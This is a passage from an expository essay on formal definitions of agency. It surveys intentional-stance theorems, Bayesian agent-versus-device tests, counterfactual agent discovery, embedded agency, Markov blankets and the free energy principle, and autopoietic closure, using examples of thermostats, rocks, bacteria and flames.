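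The goal is much less constrained. If every combination of hidden state and output earns the same reward c, the total discounted reward is c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), whatever the machine does. A thermostat that heated warm rooms and left cold ones unheated would then be just as rational as a normal one. That a constant reward makes all behaviour equally good is an old difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour.

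### Every system has a reading, and most have many

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states and consider only its policy, which gives the probability of each action the system could take after any sequence of inputs and outputs. An observer imagines an environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't detect. The system's supposed goal is to maximize the chance that success occurs at least once. If no other policy would do better in that environment, the observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

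Every system can be described as pursuing a goal in at least one way. In what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, every policy has zero chance of success. No policy does better than any other, so all of them are optimal, including those of a rock or a roulette wheel.

Requiring that the system's policy be the only optimal one might rule out such readings. An environment *specifies* a policy if every other policy does worse in it. Anyone who knew the system's goal and beliefs could then work out exactly what it would do, as a good explanation should allow. This requirement excludes the doom environment, which does not specify any policy.

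This stronger requirement separates deterministic systems from random ones. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that some environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

To see why a random policy fails, suppose a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to start by going left or right. Its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always started left and if it always started right. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of those two policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

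For any deterministic policy, one can construct an environment in which only that policy is optimal. At each step, success occurs with probability 3/4 as long as the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After the first departure, success is impossible. A system that follows the policy fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that is sure to depart at the third step gets only three chances, so it has a 1/64 probability of never succeeding. Any other departure also leaves some chance of never succeeding.

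This construction describes a rock that lies still in all weathers as believing that it will lose all chance of success if it ever moves. Because the rock is deterministic, it also passes the stronger test of being specified by a goal and beliefs. A bacterium fails that test if its tumbles are really random, so using the test as a criterion of agency would wrongly count the rock as an agent and exclude the bacterium.

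"Uniquely" here means that an interpretation of this kind determines what the system does, though many interpretations can fit the same behaviour. The probability of 3/4 could be any number strictly between 0 and 1, which gives infinitely many environments for the same policy, and there may be others of a quite different kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the observer much less freedom, but it starts from preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, while McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour and have to supply both the beliefs and the goal.

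Requiring the beliefs to follow Bayes' rule over time doesn't narrow down which systems can be described as pursuing a goal either. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal now will remain optimal for a suitably updated environment. The update conditions on what the system has observed and done, and on success not having happened yet, even if it has. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a system succeeded at its first step, and that it can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, doing A would bring a second success. If it didn't, only doing B will bring the first. The system should do B, because a second success is worth nothing. An observer who left out the condition that success hasn't happened yet would wrongly conclude that the system believed A was more likely to achieve its goal and irrationally did B.

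The result about random policies changes if the system has limited memory. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to turn off at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he turns off at each exit with probability q, he ends up on the right road with probability (1 − q) × q, which is greatest when q is one half. Among policies that need no memory, only this random one is optimal. A bacterium has little memory, so perhaps its tumbling is uniquely optimal among the policies that a cell can carry out. But the driver's beliefs can't develop consistently, because if he updated them after passing the first exit, he would turn off at the next one for certain.

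McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that agents behave in some special way that an observer could detect. They note that Dennett thought the intentional stance much more productive for some systems than for others, and that their framework can't yet be used to tell which interpretations are better. Researchers who want a stricter definition of agency therefore also penalize complicated goals, compare the goal-based description with a mechanical one, or examine what the system would do if its actions had different effects.

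### A price on complicated goals

Suppose we write each possible goal as a computer program and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ) before looking at any behaviour. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

Penalizing long descriptions addresses goals constructed to fit a system's existing behavior. Suppose a rock is described as pursuing a goal in an environment where it loses all future reward unless it lies still. The description of that environment contains a complete copy of the rock's policy, so it is at least about as long as a description of the policy alone, and specifying the reward makes it longer.

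A constant reward is harder to exclude by length, because hardly any goal is shorter. But it predicts nothing about what the system will do. If a thermostat can either heat or not heat, a goal that makes both equally good gives each record of 100 steps a probability of 2^(−100). "Keep the room warm" takes a few more bits to write down and predicts nearly every step. So a sensible score has to combine the length of the goal with how well it predicts.

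By this standard, "pursuing a goal" is a good description of a thermostat and, more or less, of a bacterium, since "go where the sugar is" is short and predicts roughly where the bacterium will end up. But it is also an excellent description of a rock, because "stay put" is very short and never makes a wrong prediction. Simplicity rules out the absurd goals we could assign to a rock, but not this sensible one. To reject it, we need a competing description that doesn't mention goals.

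### Agents and devices compared

Orseau and colleagues provide the rival. They call a description of a system a *device* if it states directly how the system responds to its inputs, and an *agent* if it states what the system is trying to achieve and derives the responses from that. Let M_g be the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals on a list, and let M_d be the same for a list of device descriptions. If the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

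P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

One test of this used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. A device responded only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ sets of rules. The table scores each kind of description by −ln M, where lower is better.

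| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also much more probable when the triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary, because simple reactions don't easily explain even an inefficient route to a balloon that is hard to reach.

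Some of the other results depend as much on the observer as on the triangle. The triangle that changed course counts as an agent only if the observer allows for a change of goal. Otherwise the agent description scores 92.1, and the device description scores better. The random triangle is classified as a device with a probability of 92 per cent, but only because the method has to choose between two bad explanations. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have scored 138.6, better than either.

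The list of goals matters even more. If an observer added "keep going round in circles" as a fifth goal, the agent description of the circling triangle would score about 5 instead of 37.5 under Orseau and colleagues' formula, which would reverse the conclusion.

Their formulas have odd consequences for the simplest systems too. If a rock could in principle move or stay put, and staying put is the only goal on the list, then after n steps without movement the agent and device descriptions both have a probability of 1/(n + 1). The rock therefore has an even chance of being an agent however long one watches it. A thermostat that has responded correctly to 50 reports of "cold" and 50 of "warm", with keeping the room near its setting as the only goal, counts as an agent by about 26 to 1. Under the device description, the response to each report has to be learned separately, which gives a probability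 of 1/51 × 1/51, while the single goal covers both responses and has a probability of 1/101. A list of devices that already included "heat when it's cold" would remove this advantage and return the thermostat to the borderline where Dennett placed it.

A bacterium would probably count as a device if the observer could see each run and tumble. A rational sugar-seeker would turn towards the sugar, so the rule for running and tumbling predicts the bacterium's random turns better than the goal does. The rule also predicts that the bacterium will swim towards saccharin, which a goal of finding food does not. But an observer who recorded only where a thousand bacteria were after an hour might well prefer to describe them by the goal.

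One could try to make the choice of lists less arbitrary by including every description a computer could run and giving shorter ones more weight. Orseau and colleagues consider this but find that a device description can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal for it to pursue, so an agent description, which states the goal directly, is shorter by at most the length of the planner. They could instead penalize devices for computing time, but the penalty wouldn't cover agents' planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals. That may be reasonable, but the system under study doesn't determine what the penalty should be.

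*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that scores for it only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their probability subjective. Still, the result doesn't depend entirely on the observer. It's hard to think of a reasonable list of descriptions in which a table of numbers would describe the go program better than something that tries to win. Cases between the go program and the thermostat leave plenty of room for dispute, and the evidence so far is thin. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grids, and tries a related method in more complex environments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists a measurable definition of goals and beliefs as a problem for mathematicians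 to solve.

### What if the action had a different effect?

A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show the problem with judging a system only by what it actually does. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

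Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, 0.3. If the ice is changed so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it should start heading left if it wants cheese. It should also start heading left if the ice stays as it was and the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left.

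A further experiment can show what the mouse's goal is. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues generalize this into a procedure that changes the rules connecting variables, one at a time, and uses the responses to work out which variables are decisions and which are goals.

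This test excludes the trivial readings discussed earlier. A system with a constant reward, or one in the doom environment, has no reason to act differently when the effects of its actions change. The test also excludes the reading in which a rock believes it must lie still or lose all hope, because the rock lies still even when the experimenter changes the real effects of moving and lying still.

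Kenton and colleagues apply the test to the thermostat by supposing that someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

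Whether the bacterium passes the test depends on what counts as its decision. If the decision is which way to travel over the next hour, it passes, because it will end up travelling the other way if the experimenter moves the sugar. If the decision is the rule by which it runs and tumbles, it seems to fail, because it keeps swimming up the gradient when saccharin is in the water, even though this no longer leads to food. The lineage might still adapt by losing the habit over many generations. An experimenter would also need to be sure that the bacterium could detect the change, since a mouse that wanted cheese but never found out about the ice would fail the test too.

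Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that every agent maximizes expected utility whatever the experimenter changes, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the procedure will find decision-theoretic agents in a system where all the agents are of that kind. It doesn't show that a worm is maximizing anything if it changes its behaviour when the experimenter changes the consequences. Without the assumptions, the procedure can report agents that aren't there.

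The test also has no rule for how much of a system's history to include. Suppose a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock, so the rock and plumber together pass the test, just as the thermostat and its designers do. An identical rock that a stream had washed into the pipe would fail the test.

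## Where an agent ends: boundaries and the free energy principle

Decision theory can't settle where an agent ends in space, because it needs that boundary before it can distinguish the agent's acts from states of the world. For example, many bacteria release enzymes that digest food in the water around them, and one could treat those enzymes as part of the bacterium or as part of its surroundings.

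### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of it, she is too small to hold an accurate model of it, and no screen or controller marks the boundary between her and the rest of the world.

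Standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment a computer could run, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) aims to turn the usual objections to AIXI as an embedded agent into theorems.

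Even defining a choice is hard for Emmy. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. To value the $5, Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of each outcome given that she takes it. This is the probability that she takes the $5 and gets that outcome, divided by the probability that she takes the $5, which is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. The statement is true because the program doesn't take the $10, and logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that concern their own provability, implies that the program will find this proof if it searches long enough.

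A worm doesn't reason about itself, so it won't get stuck in this way. But an observer who asks what the worm could have done instead has to vary the worm's act while holding the rest of the world fixed, so the observer must decide what belongs to the worm. This is harder when an agent has copies. If two robots run the same program in the same situation, we can say that each controls its own action or that a single decision controls both. Demski and Garrabrant note that the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

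### A pattern that leaves its squares behind

The Game of Life, a simple artificial world, suggests that even a complete knowledge of physics would not reveal an agent's boundary. It is a grid of squares, each either alive or dead. At each step a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are.

A glider is a group of five live squares. At each step, two of them die and two other squares come alive. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) explains that the same shape reappears after four steps, one square further along the diagonal. After eight steps the glider contains none of its original squares, so it can't be identical to any set of squares. It might be a pattern, but that pattern could include only the five live squares or also the 17 dead ones that touch them, since bringing one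 of those to life can change what the glider does next.

Randall Beer, who studies artificial life, defines gliders and other entities in terms of processes. According to *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), he sorts the ways in which a square's neighbourhood determines its next state into five classes and builds his definitions from these. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that, on his analysis, the glider meets both conditions of a well-known theory of life, one about closure and one about having a boundary. But Beer acknowledges limitations in his method and suggests two alternatives. The rules of the game give no reason to prefer any of the three, because they mention only squares and their neighbours, and a computer can run gliders without defining them.

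An observer therefore needs another principle for deciding where an agent ends. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest looking for the division that gives a system the most information relevant to its survival. A more influential proposal is to look for statistical independence.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside once one knows their values. Take a heating controller with four variables:

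- **Outer:** the room is cold half the time and warm half the time.
- **Sensory:** a sensor reports "cold" or "warm", and is right 90 per cent of the time.
- **Inner:** a memory stores the sensor's report, correctly 90 per cent of the time.
- **Active:** a heater switches on when the memory holds "cold" and off when it holds "warm", again with 90 per cent reliability.

If an observer can see only the memory, and it holds "cold", the probability that the room is cold is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the observer can also see that the sensor reads "cold", the probability is 0.9, whatever the memory holds and whatever the heater is doing. The memory no longer adds anything. Writing μ for the inner variables, η for the outer ones, s for the sensory ones and a for the active ones, the condition is

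p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) × p(η | s, a).

The heater belongs to the blanket because the memory can affect the room's later temperature only through it.

### The free energy principle, step by step

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a general theory of life and mind on such blankets. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" This reverses the question behind many theories in biology, which is what things must do in order to exist.

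1. *Motion.* A system's variables x change according to a fixed rule plus random disturbances.
2. *Steady state.* Over the timescale of interest, the probability p(x) of finding the system in each state doesn't change. The surprise of a state is −ln p(x), so improbable states have high surprise. One can then split the motion into a part that runs down the slope of surprise and a part that circulates among equally surprising states.
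3. *Blanket.* Some variables form a Markov blanket between the inside and the outside. In a single cell, the inner variables describe the cell's contents, the sensory ones its surface, and the active ones the protein filaments beneath the surface that move it. Outer variables don't directly influence inner or active ones, and inner variables don't directly influence outer or sensory ones.
4. *Beliefs.* For each state of the blanket, there is a most probable inner state and a probability distribution over outer states. One can therefore read the inner state as standing for the distribution, that is, as a belief about the outside.
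5. *Perception and action.* Both inner and active variables tend towards states of lower surprise. One can read the changes in the inner variables as perception and the changes in the active ones as action.

Suppose an animal's temperature is normally distributed around 37 °C with a standard deviation of half a degree. A temperature of 38 °C is then 2 units more surprising than 37 °C, and 39 °C is 8 units more surprising. Cooling from 39 °C to 37 °C therefore lowers the animal's surprise by definition, and nothing has to calculate the surprise.

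Free energy comes in because a belief may be inaccurate. The variational free energy is

F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D,

where D measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution over outer states. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the belief is correct. If the controller's memory stood for 99 per cent confidence that the room was cold when the correct figure was 90 per cent, D would be about 0.07. Variational free energy takes its name from its mathematical form and isn't a store of energy that an organism could use.

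Friston and colleagues don't regard the principle as a theory that an experiment could refute. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to help calculate the path of a particular ball but not to learn how to throw one. However, a model of a particular organism built using the free energy principle can be wrong.

### Preferences as expected observations

Friston and colleagues connect the free energy principle with expected utility theory by treating a state's probability as a measure of its value, on the grounds that a creature's probable states are characteristic of it. This is hard to accept as an account of preference, because it implies that an animal that was hungry nine hours out of ten would value being hungry more than being full, even if it ate whenever it could.

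Active inference, the theory of behaviour that Friston and others have developed alongside the principle, avoids this by letting the modeller specify which observations a creature prefers. Variational free energy concerns past and present observations, but, as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) explains, goal-seeking behaviour depends on *expected* free energy, which looks ahead. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, describe it as a trade-off between getting preferred observations and learning about the world. A common way to write the expected free energy of a plan π is

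G(π) = −Σ q(o | π) ln p(o) − I(π).

Here q(o | π) is the probability of observing o if the creature follows plan π, and I(π) is how much it can expect to learn about the hidden state of the world. Active inference represents the creature's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, p(o). In this sense, a creature "expects" food if it is disposed to get it, even if it has no good reason to predict that it will.

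If the utility of an observation is ln p(o), the first term of G is negative expected utility. Conversely, making p(o) proportional to e^(U(o)) turns any utilities over a finite list of observations into preferences of this kind. A creature then maximizes expected utility if it always takes the plan with the lowest G and every available plan offers the same amount of information. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the creature instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−G), which is Ortega and Braun's formula for a chooser that makes mistakes, with −G in place of utility.

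The two theories can disagree about very simple choices when plans differ in how much information they offer. Suppose an animal's preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to food and 0.2 to no food, and it can learn only whether food has turned up.

| Option | Expected utility | Information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for certain | −0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| An 80 per cent chance of food | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
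| No food for certain | −1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

The animal prefers food to no food, but it also prefers an 80 per cent chance of food to certain food. This violates Independence, because replacing a one-fifth chance of food with a one-fifth chance of no food has made the option better for the animal. An expected utility maximizer also seeks information, but only if it can use it to make better choices later. The animal gives up the certainty of food for information that it has no further use for.

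The conflict shrinks as preferences grow stronger. If p(o) gives food a probability of 0.999, certain food has a G of 0.001 and an 80 per cent chance of food has a G of about 0.88, so the animal takes the certain food. It would still rank a 99.9 per cent chance slightly above certainty. Choosing by expected free energy only approximates maximising expected utility, unless the information term is the same for every plan.

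### Two definitions of a blanket

*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the foundations of the free energy principle, describes the principle's earlier form as "a physicist's intuition" that lacked rigorous mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found specific gaps. Some of Friston's papers defined a blanket by influence, so that inside and outside affect each other only through the variables between them, while others defined it by statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

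For example, suppose a membrane is open or shut at random each minute, and one variable inside the cell and one outside both record whether it was open a minute ago. Neither variable influences the other, but the two always agree, and knowing whether the membrane is open now doesn't help to predict either of them. Inside and outside are therefore strongly dependent given the membrane's present state, so the membrane is a blanket by the first definition but not by the second.

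Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the "free energy lemma", which was originally used to infer from a system's motion that its inner variables carry beliefs. They showed that one of the extra assumptions in later papers forces the variables into a chain in which the sensory variables no longer directly influence the inner ones, so it is doubtful whether the name "sensory" still fits.

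Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepting some of these points but denying that any of them undermines the principle. They say that the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions, which early versions had not made explicit, and that the counterexamples don't have the required form. This answers the charge of error by narrowing the claim, but leaves open how many real systems the principle covers.

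The beliefs raise a separate problem. In the 2022 version, Friston and colleagues define the belief as the correct distribution over outer states, which makes D zero. Biehl and colleagues had already noted that the lemma becomes trivially true if one lets the belief depend on the blanket and sets it equal to the correct distribution. Friston and colleagues ask whether talk of inference is then "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most probable path of the inner and active variables matches that of a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to estimate a changing quantity from noisy readings. This match is informative, but an engineer gives a filter a model of its target, whereas Friston and colleagues derive the model from the statistics of the system they describe.

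### How many systems qualify

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied systems with linear equations, random noise and weak interactions, the simplest that could meet the conditions. When the interactions are very weak, an approximate blanket exists. As the interactions get stronger, the inside and outside generally become dependent on each other if the same blanket variable influences both, much as in the membrane example. The effects cancel out only for special combinations of interaction strengths.

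The derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examined also requires that circulating motion doesn't cross between the four groups of variables. This holds only if influences between groups are symmetric, so that a sensor, for example, affects the room as much as the room affects it. Living things constantly take in some substances and push out others, and their sense organs are useful because they respond to the world without changing it much.

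Their other main objection is that the principle describes how the system moves on average when the blanket is in a given state, and this average leaves out the history needed to predict what happens next. Suppose an animal's skin is lukewarm both when the day is warming up and when it is cooling down. Averaged over all such moments, the outside temperature isn't changing, although at each moment it is either rising or falling. In simulations, the path that followed the average motion drifted away from the real one, even with very little noise and an agent that observed its surroundings without affecting them.

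Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, concedes that these derivations are largely correct, but proposes to save the principle by applying it to whole paths instead of momentary states. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) defines blankets this way. This definition solves the membrane problem, because someone who knows the membrane's whole history can predict both variables, and learning one tells them nothing more about the other.

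But the path version also weakens the principle's claim about behaviour. As Friston and colleagues explain, the least surprising path is the one a system would take without random disturbances. Saying that an animal approximately follows this path means that it behaves roughly as its own dynamics determine, which is as true of an animal starving to death as of one looking for food.

Another reply is to accept approximate blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work that weakens the definition to "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. In that work, the chance of finding such a blanket between parts of a system approaches certainty as the number of variables grows. The weaker definition may be reasonable for a cell, since no membrane is perfectly sealed, but if nearly every large system has soft blankets, we learn little about a system by finding one.

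### Chemical spots and empty disks

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) looks for blankets in a system that resembles a population of organisms. It simulates two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface, forming spots that take in one of the chemicals, grow, divide, compete with their neighbours and die.

Pearson measured how much information the concentration in a spot's core carried about the concentration just outside it, and found 0.075 nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits). If the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge were a blanket, this figure should have dropped to zero once Pearson took the flow into account, but it rose to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so for a given flow, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside. Taking into account the concentrations at the edge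 itself reduced the figure only to 0.061.

A thicker boundary worked much better. When Pearson used a band of the surrounding chemicals about as wide as the spot's radius, the dependence between the core and the region beyond the band almost vanished. But it also almost vanished for disks of equal size placed where there was no spot, and with a thinner band. The blanket therefore comes from diffusion, and finding one doesn't help identify the spots.

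Pearson points out that the test has limits. It summarized the inside and the outside with one number each at single moments, while the theory may concern histories. The simulated chemistry also lacks the random disturbances that Friston's derivation assumes. The empty disks are still a useful control, and anyone who claims that a blanket marks out an organism should compare it with a blanket around a similar patch of surroundings.

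### The burglar alarm

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to simplify calculations. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a burglar alarm that responds to movement, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat could cause. A power surge can also set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

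The power surge is in the blanket because of its place in a model, not because it is part of a physical boundary around the movement. A more detailed model, with other ways of setting off the alarm, would have a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues call such blankets "Pearl blankets" and reserve "Friston blankets" for supposed physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. They argue that the mathematics alone can't justify treating a Pearl blanket as a Friston blanket. Using a model to make inferences about a cell doesn't show that the cell itself makes inferences about its environment.

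*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two uses of the Markov blanket lie on a continuum. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) instead places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Friston and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that they start from a probabilistic description of a system, in which only independence can separate a thing from everything else. That is a good reason to look for blankets once one has chosen the variables, but a biologist who chooses "inside the membrane" and "outside the membrane" as variables has already drawn the boundary. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the organism's own activity produces the boundary and the blanket only describes it.

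### Bodies that never settle

In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave disputes the assumption of a steady state. The free energy principle equates survival with keeping the same most likely pattern of activity. According to New Books Network's summary, Nave argues that the principle can't explain living organisms because they are inherently unstable. Over a week, for example, a tadpole's most probable form has a tail and no legs, so if staying alive meant keeping that form, turning into a frog would be a kind of failure.

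Friston and colleagues' framework offers two answers. The first is that the probabilities have to stay constant only over a particular timescale, and the second is that the path version doesn't need a steady state. The first answer works well for body temperature over an afternoon but not for a whole life, since the only steady state a mortal animal reaches in the long run is death. The modeller therefore has to pick a timescale on which the animal persists, which requires knowing what counts as the same animal. The path version can include the change from tadpole to frog, but, as with the starving animal, it no longer distinguishes staying alive from anything else the animal's dynamics might lead to. The Transmitter reports that Nave looks for a better account in the way an organism's parts maintain one another.

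### Candles and pendulums

Friston, Da Costa and Parr apply the principle to "anything that exists" and has a Markov blanket. Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam, for example, affect each other only by shaking it. They can fall into a common rhythm, so that the position of one pendulum is a good guide to the position of the other. The beam's motion serves as a blanket, at least in the path version, and one could read either pendulum's position as a belief about the other's. Friston and colleagues accept this symmetry, and say that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external" and tell the same story. The pond around a bacterium would then be making inferences about the cell.

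They do mention that the straightforward version of the principle applies only if the inner variables and the active variables each outnumber the sensory ones. This probably excludes a pendulum, which has only a position and a speed, but is much less likely to exclude a candle flame, which has a great many internal variables.

Critics have cited flames as counterexamples for a different reason, namely that their boundaries move. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that organisms' boundaries move too, and responds by allowing Markov blankets to move. If this succeeds, both bacteria and flames would have Markov blankets.

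Even if a system's free energy behaves as expected, that isn't evidence that the system has beliefs. The equations for the chemical spots contain no beliefs, yet when Pearson calculated a variational free energy for them, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards. A crude measure of how far the spot's shape was from the average followed almost the same curve.

Active inference can make finer distinctions, because a creature that chooses by expected free energy has to predict what it would observe under each of several plans. Biehl and colleagues point out that their criticisms don't affect models that assume such a creature from the start. A biologist could fit one of these models to an animal's behaviour and compare it with a model of a creature that makes no predictions, as Orseau and colleagues did with the triangle. A flame would fail this test, since no part of it appears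 to represent the results of burning differently. The bacterium would probably fail too, because its rule for running and tumbling depends only on the sugar it has already met. The test would separate creatures that plan from those that don't, but it would group the bacterium with the flame, even though the bacterium has several ways of keeping itself alive and the flame has only one.

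## Self-maintenance as a definition of agency

One tradition in theoretical biology starts from the difference between how a bacterium and a candle flame sustain themselves. Its proponents look for an agent's boundary and goals in how the agent's parts produce one another, so that an observer doesn't have to supply them.

### Enzymes, membranes and closure

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the tradition's best-known term, *autopoietic*, or self-producing. They applied it to living cells because a cell's network of reactions makes the cell's own components, including its boundary. A bacterium's enzymes, for example, build the fatty molecules of its membrane. Without the membrane, the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

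Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, sketches a minimal cell of this kind with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and the molecules of M assemble into a membrane around the rest. Each turn of the loop uses one food molecule and produces one membrane molecule, one waste molecule and one additional A. The parts also have to work at matching rates. If the membrane loses ten molecules a minute, the loop has to turn ten times a minute to replace them. If the membrane lets food in too slowly, the loop runs down, and if it lets food in too fast, the cell bursts.

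The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio made the idea more exact by separating processes from the constraints on them. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it, as when an enzyme speeds up a reaction or a membrane controls which molecules pass through. Over hours or days, though, enzymes and membranes wear out, and other processes have to replace them. A system has organizational closure if its own processes produce the constraints that those processes need. Such a system still depends on its surroundings. A cell takes in food from outside, but it makes the machinery that handles the food.

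*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) uses closure to distinguish organisms from flames and whirlpools, which don't produce and repair the constraints that sustain them. A candle flame, for example, doesn't make its wick. Barandiaran makes a related point about tornadoes and Bénard cells, the rolling currents that form in a liquid heated from below. They can't act to prevent their own disappearance when the weather changes or the heating stops.

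The line isn't perfectly sharp. The flame does produce one of its constraints, the air current that feeds it, so it differs from a cell in how many constraints it produces and how much they depend on one another. Barandiaran accepts that intermediate cases exist, such as large thunderstorms whose parts help sustain the storm in different ways. Viruses are also hard to classify. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count a virus as autonomous, because it needs a host's machinery to renew itself, although it can take part in agent-like processes inside the host.

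### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) builds a definition of agency on these ideas. It derives three conditions from the everyday notion that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment.

*Individuality* requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell builds its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with an argument that draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. It follows that some individuals exist without an observer's help, but not that every agent does. This argument doesn't rule out that a thermostat is an agent, even if its identity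 depends on the people who use it.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. One could try to measure this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One could also look for statistical signs of influence, but a person who dives off a cliff moves almost exactly like one who falls off, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

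dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

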